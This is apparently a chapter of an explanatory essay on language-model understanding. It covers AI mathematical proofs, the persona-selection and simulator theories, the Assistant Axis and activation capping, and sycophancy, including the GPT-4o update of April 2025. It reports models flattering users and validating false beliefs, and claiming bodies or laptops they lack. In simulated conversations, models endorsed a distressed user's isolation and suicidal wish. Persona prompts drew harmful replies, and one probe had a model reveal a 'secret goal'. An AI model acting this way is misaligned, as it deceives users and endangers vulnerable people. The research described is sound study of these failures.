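By autumn 2026 the sceptic also had to explain a series of mathematical results. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on 8 September that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a single internal model. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and that each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computation. In November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, followed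 by two proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP on a single day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that one came from Anthropic and the other from OpenAI, with different bounds.

One of the October results was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. It concerns equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b in arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. If the conjecture is true, finding values that satisfy just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. No fast method would then exist unless one also exists for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. The clock must have many hours, because on a 12-hour clock random values would already satisfy about 8% of the equations.

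The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Earlier attempts relied on two known codes (redundant ways of writing information) and got stuck, according to Aaronson (2026) in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. The AI found a new code that gets around the limits of both. The release included a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

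No corpus contained this proof, so the model can't have looked it up. The result also didn't depend on a reader's generous impression, as a fluent conversation might. The proof combines known techniques with a new construction, so a sceptic can still call it interpolation. But a definition that broad would also cover most of what human mathematicians publish, so interpolation would no longer be evidence of missing understanding.

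Imitation also fails to explain such results, at least on its own. If 5% of the attempts at some type of problem in a corpus are correct, the model with the lowest pretraining loss will be correct 5% of the time. Training on checkable tasks instead rewards success, whether or not anyone has ever written the successful answer. Developers often add a penalty, β, for moving away from the original model. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one nothing, the best possible model then gives each answer x the probability

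> new q(x) = q(x)·e^(r(x)/β) / Σ q(y)·e^(r(y)/β)

where q is the original model's distribution and r the reward. With β at 1, the share of correct answers rises from 5% to about 13%. With β at 0.2, it rises to 89%.

The formula only multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. That fits the view that post-training draws out what a base model contains. But a model can give some probability to every step of a long proof even if nobody has ever written those steps in that order, and repeated rounds of reward can make the whole sequence likely.

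Some readers accept the proofs but deny that they show understanding. *A Discovery by Accident?*, by vzocca, describes an earlier AI proof, which overturned a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as a product of "truth-blind generation". The phrase suits pretraining, whose loss does not measure truth, much better than it suits training that rewards only correct answers. The OpenAI model also seems to have spent much of its effort checking its own work. Zvi infers this from its reasoning traces, the text such models write before they answer.

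Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the logical validity of a model's reasoning trace had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical traces. A trace that reads like careful checking is therefore weaker evidence than a proof that passes a checker.

A different complaint is that a proof may not explain its result. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines, and an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objected that mathematics is about why something is true, and that this proof does not explain why. That is a gap for anyone who thinks understanding a theorem includes being able to explain it, but it does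 not arise in every case. After Moshkovitz and several colleagues spent weeks on the Unique Games proof with help from GPT-6 Astra, she could lecture on its main ideas.

Some philosophers have a stricter standard. Paul Boghossian argues that someone reasons only if they take their premises to justify their conclusion. No proof can show that a model does this. The mathematical results refute the claim that a system trained on prediction is limited to what people have already written. Whether they also show understanding depends partly on how strictly one defines it.

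### Reliability on simple questions

The models that produce new mathematics can also fail questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions in families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year got it wrong in four attempts, so the test concentrates on known weak points.

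The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in several tries was enough, all five reached 100%. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated runs and across the variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of this drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time on independent attempts will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop was much larger for weaker models. One could solve nearly every family when given several tries, but only 18.6% of them consistently.

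*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability that a model can lack. Sampling stability is how consistent its choices are when the same prompt runs again, and perturbation stability is how consistent they are when the prompt changes in ways that should make no difference. Lowering the temperature can improve sampling stability without affecting perturbation stability, because a model may answer each wording the same way every time but still answer two wordings differently.

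These results do not show that the popular argument is right, because a model that sometimes solves a problem has the means to solve it, and people also make mistakes on easy tasks. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the test is a poor guide to how often a model misreads a typed message. But it is evidence against treating one impressive answer as proof of a dependable skill. A user receives one reply to one wording of a question, and may be using a small, cheap model instead of the best one available.

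### Why a proof is a poor guide to a conversation

In Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers guessed that a model that could produce the Navier–Stokes result would be capable of "lots of other things". He may well be right about tasks that resemble mathematics, where the problem is fully stated and a program or an expert can check the answer.

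A message from a person in distress, such as "I can't do this any more", leaves out most of what a good reply would depend on, and no checker can grade the reply. OpenAI could discard the failed attempts at its 4,000 problems and publish the rest, but a person in distress reads a bad reply before anyone can discard it.

Researchers therefore can't infer a model's abilities from the fact that it was trained to predict text, and have to establish each one separately. They have established that models can track grammatical number, to a fair extent that they can track an Othello board, and beyond reasonable doubt that they can prove theorems. None of this evidence concerns a model's judgement about a troubled stranger.

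A model could also predict the replies on a forum without learning which of them helped. It would need a good representation of how people reply to posts there.

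## The chatbot as an imitated speaker

How someone replies to a post depends on who is replying. A nurse and a frightened parent write differently about the same illness, and a person who opens with a joke will probably joke again. A model can therefore predict a reply better if it works out what kind of person is writing. The corpus rarely includes this information, but the first few words of a reply often reveal it.

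In a formula, the prediction is an average over the possible speakers, weighted by how likely each one is given the text so far:

> P(next token | context) = Σ P(next token | speaker, context) × P(speaker | context)

On the invented forum, 70% of the replies were kind, 20% joking and 10% hostile. Suppose that each kind of reply comes from a different type of person, and that "Oh great" opens 1% of the kind replies, 10% of the jokes and 20% of the hostile replies. Of the replies with this opening, about 15% are kind, 43% joking and 43% hostile, so the two words raise the probability that the writer is hostile from 10% to 43%. The same calculation applies if the model generated the two words itself, so a chance draw at the start can change what kind of person the model goes on to imitate.

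### Inferring an author from text

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each. The articles had no labels showing which type of author had written them.

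The network learned to write as one author at a time. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. A probe that read the network's internal numbers at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy, which is about the best possible. If each token is one statement and the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes both sets has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five statements from only one of them, so the best possible guess is right 97.9% of the time.

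Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average state for the first type of author, and the network then wrote as that type 89% of the time. So the network carried information about the author and used it, which are the two conditions for an internal representation. But it had no consistent beliefs of its own, since it contradicted itself from one article to the next.

Andreas describes a similar result from 2017 with real text, which is much messier. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One number inside the network predicted whether a reviewer's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Fixing that number high made the network write favourable reviews, and fixing it low made it write unfavourable ones. Models then and for some years afterwards often lost track of the speaker. In one of Andreas's examples from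 a GPT-3 model, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them when they were a child.

### The model and its characters

In September 2022 a writer known as janus published *Simulators*, an influential essay on the idea. It distinguishes the model, which janus calls a simulator, from the characters in the text the model produces. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which apply to both a person with plans and a rock but have no plans themselves. A model can write an ambitious villain and then the villain's downfall, so a character's aims are not necessarily the model's.

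In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest that a chatbot plays a character, but they think the comparison with an actor is misleading, because an actor knows the part beforehand. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object can play without picking one, by giving answers that are consistent with its earlier answers. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

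The character that a chatbot plays can be undecided in the same way. At the start of a conversation many characters fit the text, and each message makes some of them less likely. A user can therefore lead the chatbot, deliberately or not, into playing a character its developers didn't intend. A model may also write about itself as if it had a body and feared death, because the speaker who says "I" is human in nearly all the dialogue people have written.

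Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models and said it was unclear how reinforcement learning affected that account. This left out the most important case, because nearly everyone who uses a chatbot uses a post-trained one.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic addressed that case with what they call the persona selection model. They propose that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. The Assistant is something like a character in a story that the model writes. One can discuss its aims and beliefs, as one discusses Hamlet's, without deciding whether the model itself has any.

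On this theory, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Researchers found in 2025 that models trained to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program may well be malicious in other ways, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely. The broad effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, so that writing it was evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions.

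This result fits the theory well, but the opposite result might have fit too. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so the theory's defenders could also have explained a model that stayed friendly. In another experiment, the opposite result would have been harder to explain. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. They seem to have inferred when the speaker lived.

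Chatbots also sometimes write as if they were human. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues describe two stranger cases. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and even to have miscopied a number from the screen by hand.

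Probably nobody trained a chatbot to claim to have a blazer, so Marks and colleagues infer that the model was drawing on human personas from its training data. The phrase "our ancestors" is weak evidence for this, because people nearly always use it when they write about human evolution, and a model could learn it without simulating anyone. The laptop is better evidence, because a person with a keyboard and a screen might make the same copying error, so the false details fit together as parts of one imagined speaker.

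The corpus also contains fictional machines. Researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclip-making is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, and it would be a very odd goal for post-training to produce.

### How much a persona explains

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas matter but not that they explain everything. They discuss several competing views of what underlies the Assistant. The right-hand column of the table shows how each one applies to a chatbot that encourages a lonely user to withdraw from other people.

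| View | What is behind the Assistant | Possible source of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A neutral program that runs the character | The Assistant's traits, or a faulty simulation of them |
| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between characters | A learned habit of switching to whichever character keeps users talking |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | The actor's own aims |
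| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant appears | A plot in which the helper goes bad |
| Shoggoth | An alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask | Goals of the model that belong to no character |

If the operating system view is right, a developer who understood the Assistant completely would never be surprised by what the chatbot does. If the router view is right, the chatbot could act to keep users engaged even if none of its characters has that goal.

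One experiment counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor. Researchers wrote messages in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it avoids, such as a request for help with a mass poisoning. Each message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. In one version, the model wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The base model wrote each outcome about half the time. The Assistant's preferences had affected how the post-trained model continued the user's message.

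Some evidence points the other way. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat format, it treated them as a line in a computer file and wrote the rest of the file, much as a base model might. Marks and colleagues conclude that such observations don't settle which view is right. In a shorter summary of the theory, they add that they are unsure whether it will hold as post-training gets longer, since that could make models less like any persona in the corpus.

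*Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls the Assistant character a "privileged persona" because developers design it to be stable, while other roles come and go. But *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an argument by the writer nostalgebraist that the character is badly underspecified. On this view, developers invented a helpful machine that did not yet exist and left the model to fill in the rest from scattered material. If so, a conversation could easily supply details that the developers never intended.

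### Measuring distance from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure how far a model has moved from the Assistant. They studied three models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Pairing each of a role's five prompts with every question gave 1,200 replies per role.

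A second AI system removed the replies in which the model did not play its role. The researchers then recorded the activations, the lists of numbers inside the network, at a middle layer for the remaining replies. They averaged these over all the tokens in each role's replies to get one list per role. They also collected replies from the model as its ordinary self.

The roles differed most along a single direction. Fantastical characters such as the bard and the ghost were at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant were at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the ordinary Assistant was only 0.03 from one end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from both ends.

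Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly:

> axis = average for the Assistant − average for the roles that the model fully played

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for the Assistant and (1, −3) for the roles. The axis is the difference between these averages, (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), which works like the weights of a probe. The Assistant's average scores 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2, and the roles' average scores 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8. A reply with the list (2, 1) scores 2, so it is somewhat less like the Assistant than usual.

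To see whether post-training had created this direction, the researchers ran the Gemma replies through the base model. The main direction among the roles was nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical, so the base model could distinguish the roles in text that another model had written. The researchers then tested base models more directly by steering them, which means adding a multiple of the axis to their activations, as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant's end made the models write more often about supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and less often about religious callings. The Assistant therefore seems to have developed from helpful people in the corpus, with its identity as an AI added only later.

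Steering the finished models away from the Assistant led to claims of human experience. When a system prompt told Qwen to act as an economist, it normally still wrote that it was a language model from Alibaba. After steering, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to invent names for non-human characters instead, and Llama did both. Under stronger steering, the models tended to write mystical, theatrical prose.

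Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful replies to 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona likely to go along with a harmful request. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, depending on the model. The same requests without a persona produced harmful replies only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering reduced harmful replies mostly by leading the model to answer in a harmless way rather than refuse.

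Constant steering also affects replies that need no correction, so the researchers developed a gentler method, activation capping. It changes a list of activations only if its score falls below a limit:

> new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the score and τ is the limit. With a limit of 3, the reply that scored 2 becomes (2.6, 1.8), which scores 3, and the Assistant's average does not change. The researchers set the limit so that about a quarter of the scores in a large collection of replies were below it. They applied the limit in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

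Capping reduced harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60% in these two models, without lowering their overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the prompts had been so effective that this reduction still leaves roughly a quarter to a third of the replies harmful.

### Why emotional conversations move the model

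A model can drift away from the Assistant's end of the axis even if no user assigns it a persona. Lu and colleagues had three other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with each model, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

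The user's latest message mattered most to where the next reply fell on the axis, and its content alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation. Requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant. Messages in which users disclosed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to describe its inner experience moved it away.

The study establishes this pattern but not its cause. The formula for predicting a speaker suggests a likely explanation. In human writing, colleagues or consultants usually answer requests for checklists, while friends, relatives, lovers or characters in novels more often answer confessions of fear. An emotional message would then raise the probability of these more intimate speakers, whose replies are less like the Assistant's.

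Offering comfort doesn't necessarily have this effect, since steering towards the Assistant made therapist characters more common. The change would come when the model starts to write as a close companion instead of a professional. Some of the measured movement may also come from the subject matter, because words about grief produce different activations from words about code, regardless of who is writing.

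Practical work does not reliably prevent drift either. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations and found drift in long coding sessions. Some models began to drift almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly drifted at all. The sessions were much longer than the coding conversations in Lu and colleagues' study, which may explain the different results. A single inserted text meant to restore the assistant's manner largely did so.

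Replies near the Assistant's end of the axis were very rarely harmful, but distance from the Assistant does not in itself make a reply harmful. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but a model playing the demon gave harmful answers more often. Over 2,750 opening exchanges, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers to a following question was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

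### Two simulated users in distress

Lu and colleagues also followed individual conversations in detail. In one, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience that they were afraid to share with anyone else. Qwen presented itself as a companion who would always listen. It supported the user's plan to withdraw from other people and wrote, "I will be with you forever". It did not suggest contacting anyone else, and it missed a possible allusion to suicide.

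In the other conversation, a simulated user became attached to Llama. Llama's replies were cautious at first, but it later wrote that it had never interacted with anyone like this user. Near the end, the user wrote that they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama's reply endorsed the wish and did not treat it as an emergency. In both conversations, the model's score on the axis fell gradually before its worst replies.

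The researchers then replayed the conversations with the same user messages but capped the activations. Qwen's replies still offered support but pointed the user towards other people. Llama's replies also encouraged contact with others, and they treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. This is better evidence than the falling scores alone, because changing the activations changed the replies. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the new replies were the best possible.

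These are two conversations with simulated users, so they show that such replies can happen but not how often real people receive them. The models were also weaker than the leading commercial ones, and none reasoned before answering. Because the users' messages followed a fixed script, we can't see how a user would have reacted to the better replies. The transcripts also don't separate drift from sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear, because in both conversations the model agreed with what the user already wanted.

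### What readers add

People saw understanding in computer output long before language models existed. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that imitated a psychotherapist using hand-written rules, without learning from text or using probabilities. The program found the most important keyword in the user's sentence and used a rule for that keyword to rearrange the sentence into a reply.

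One rule matched any sentence that contained "you" and later "me". It kept the words between them, put "What makes you think I" in front and added "you" at the end, so "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you". A similar rule could turn "I can't do this any more" into "How long have you felt that you can't do this any more?" The question sounds attentive, but the program has no information about what "this" is and would ask the same question if the user were talking about a crossword.

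Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient imagines that reason and the knowledge and insight behind it, and so still feels heard.

Weizenbaum's follow-up paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), points out that the sample conversation in the earlier paper seems continuous, although every reply except the last responds only to the line just before it. The program was meant to keep the conversation going even if it had to hide its misunderstandings. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room.

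This story is weaker evidence than people often assume. The secretary may have wanted privacy for her writing, as she might for a diary, without believing that the program understood it. Weizenbaum also told users to imagine they were talking to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role, and the replies quickly got worse when they did not.

Recent experiments give firmer evidence that feeling understood by a chatbot is a poor test of whether it has understood. Raters in the *HEART* study preferred a model's supportive reply to a person's more often than the reverse. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people felt better understood by a chatbot that had asked them questions, but they also accepted more of its faulty advice.

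Today's models base their replies on more than ELIZA did. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used texts that convey emotion without the usual keywords, and found that probes could detect the emotion in models' activations. The probes worked equally well on base models and post-trained ones, so models seem to learn to recognise emotion from human writing in pretraining. Post-training can then encourage a warm response. Marks and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly and with empathy. A comforting reply may thus depend on a fairly accurate reading of the user's mood, so it is natural for the user to assume that the chatbot has a caring person's other qualities too.

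### Expressing care and acting on it

A friend who writes "I'm here with you" can visit, phone a relative or ask again tomorrow, and may start to worry if the messages stop. A language model learned the phrase from people who could do these things, but learning it did not give the model those abilities. In an ordinary chat product, the model produces text when the user sends a message, so nothing happens if the user stops writing unless the developer has built a separate feature for that.

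The promise to deliver snacks while wearing a blue blazer has the same fault as "I'm here with you". Both would make sense from a person in that situation, and both imply a body that the chatbot does not have. The customer would have discovered the mistake when nobody arrived with the snacks, but a lonely user may never discover it, because "I'm here with you" gives no time or place for someone to appear.

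What a chatbot can do depends mostly on the product around it. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model with access to email or a bank account can cause real effects while it plays a role, and that a user who loses money as a result will not care that the model was only playing a character. The product also affects whether a chatbot can deliver the help it offers. If a developer connects it to a staffed crisis service, its offer to find the user someone to talk to can be true whether or not anything in the model cares about the user. Qwen had no such connection when it promised to stay with its user forever, and it could write again only after the user did.

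## Why chatbots agree with the people they talk to

When Qwen supported a simulated user's plan to withdraw from other people, it agreed with something the user already wanted. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Because users are often right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement in their Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Agreement is inappropriate when a model validates a claim, a preference or a user's view of themselves that calls for correction or doubt.

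Suppose a user writes, "My sister hasn't answered me for two days, so she must hate me." The reply "Waiting that long must hurt" is empathetic, because it recognises the feeling without accepting the conclusion. "Could she just be busy?" disagrees politely. "You're right, and you deserve better" is sycophantic, because two days of silence is poor evidence of hatred. A reply can also contradict the user and still be sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

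Researchers can detect sycophancy without deciding who is right, by changing only the user's opinion and seeing whether the reply changes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. Comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to like it and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. *When the market asks no price* reports a similar result from the ELEPHANT test, in which models affirmed whichever side the user presented in 48% of moral conflicts.

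Imitation is one possible cause of sycophancy. A model that imitates people well will agree with a user about as often as people would in the same conversation. That may already be too often, and post-training can make the model agree even more often.

### Agreement in human dialogue

People often talk to those who share their views, and a friend who hears one side of a quarrel often takes that side. On a forum for believers in a conspiracy theory, most replies to a statement of the theory support it, so a base model that continues such a thread will usually produce supportive replies too.

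Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. They infer that pretraining and training on example dialogues probably both contributed, but the result doesn't show how much came from each.

Comparisons with people suggest that imitation is only part of the explanation. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed their actions in 51% of cases.

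The models may look worse compared with these human answers than they would compared with a friend's. According to an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the human answers to general requests for advice came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists. Both are probably franker than most people are in private.

### How reward training amplifies a preference

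Training on ratings can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. The formula is the same as for checkable tasks, except that the reward now comes from a model of what raters like:

> new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. As before, a smaller penalty β allows larger changes.

In an invented example, a user writes, "Everyone at work is against me." The starting model validates this belief in 40% of its replies and questions it in the other 60%. The reward is 1.0 for validating replies and 0.5 for questioning ones, and β is 0.25.

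| Reply | Old share | Reward | e^(reward/β) | Old share × e^(reward/β) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating | 40% | 1.0 | 54.6 | 21.8 | 83% |
| Questioning | 60% | 0.5 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 17% |

Only the difference between the rewards matters. The same difference would raise the validating share to only 52% with β at 1, and to 99% with β at 0.1.

Even a weak preference among raters can produce these rewards. In the usual reward model, the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first reply's reward minus the second's. A difference of 0.5 means a 62% chance. Raters who choose the validating reply 62% of the time can therefore produce a chatbot that validates 83% of the time.

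*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves more generally that this kind of training increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing replies are more common among high-reward replies than among replies overall. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it had validated the belief 1% of the time, the rewards in the example would have raised this to only 7%.

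Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with the reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest.

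### What raters prefer

The first detailed evidence about raters came from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train its models. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply a rater would choose, though raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, but a preference of 56% to 44% would be enough to raise the validating share in the example from 40% to 64%.

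The researchers also tested replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test favoured the sycophantic replies, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

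Bhattacharjee and colleagues reexamined the question with three sets of human preferences. In the Anthropic data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and almost disappeared in Community Alignment, a set of ratings from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreement with correct claims, so the common explanation that raters simply like flattery is too broad.

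When users made unjustified claims about morality or other people, agreeable replies had a 23-percentage-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, but raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable replies. How much a chatbot learns to agree may therefore depend on whom its developer asks to rate replies.

When a model judges replies, its grading criteria can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

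The researchers then trained a small Llama model with these judges. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the criteria emphasised the value and in 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. The difference was small but still growing when training stopped, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it.

### How agreement affects people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the Reddit community that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The table shows how sycophantic replies changed participants' average ratings compared with non-sycophantic replies.

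| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Participants trusted replies labelled as AI less than those labelled as human, but both affected their judgement equally.

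Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to use the same source again. A developer who trains on such ratings, or measures success by how many people return, will tend to make sycophancy worse.

The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The experiments also measured attitudes soon after the exchange, so they don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

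### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, between 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the updated model uncritically praised virtually any idea, including destructive ones.

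The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which the company acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

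The earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives questioning replies 0.2 more reward than validating ones, which reduces the share of validating replies from 40% to 23%. If users' clicks then add 0.7 to the reward for validating replies, those replies earn 0.5 more than questioning ones overall, and their share rises to 83%. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's account does not include the real weights.

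OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The update did well on the other automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended largely on what users liked.

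By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. GPT-4o remained in use, and lawsuits over its replies followed.

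In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how a user feels about one reply, but the effects of a chatbot's agreement may appear only after many replies.

### The feedback loop in long conversations

In a long conversation, agreement can build up on both sides. The model's earlier replies are part of its context, so once it has called an idea brilliant, continuing consistently usually means praising the idea again. This can happen whether or not the model drifts from the Assistant persona. The user may take each reply as fresh support and state the idea more confidently, which makes further agreement even more likely.

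Personal context makes models more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A long earlier conversation with personal content raised it by about 2 points. An equally long one about science, mathematics and coding lowered it by 1.5, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. The conversations were fixed in advance, so the study did not test whether agreeing once makes a model more likely to agree again.

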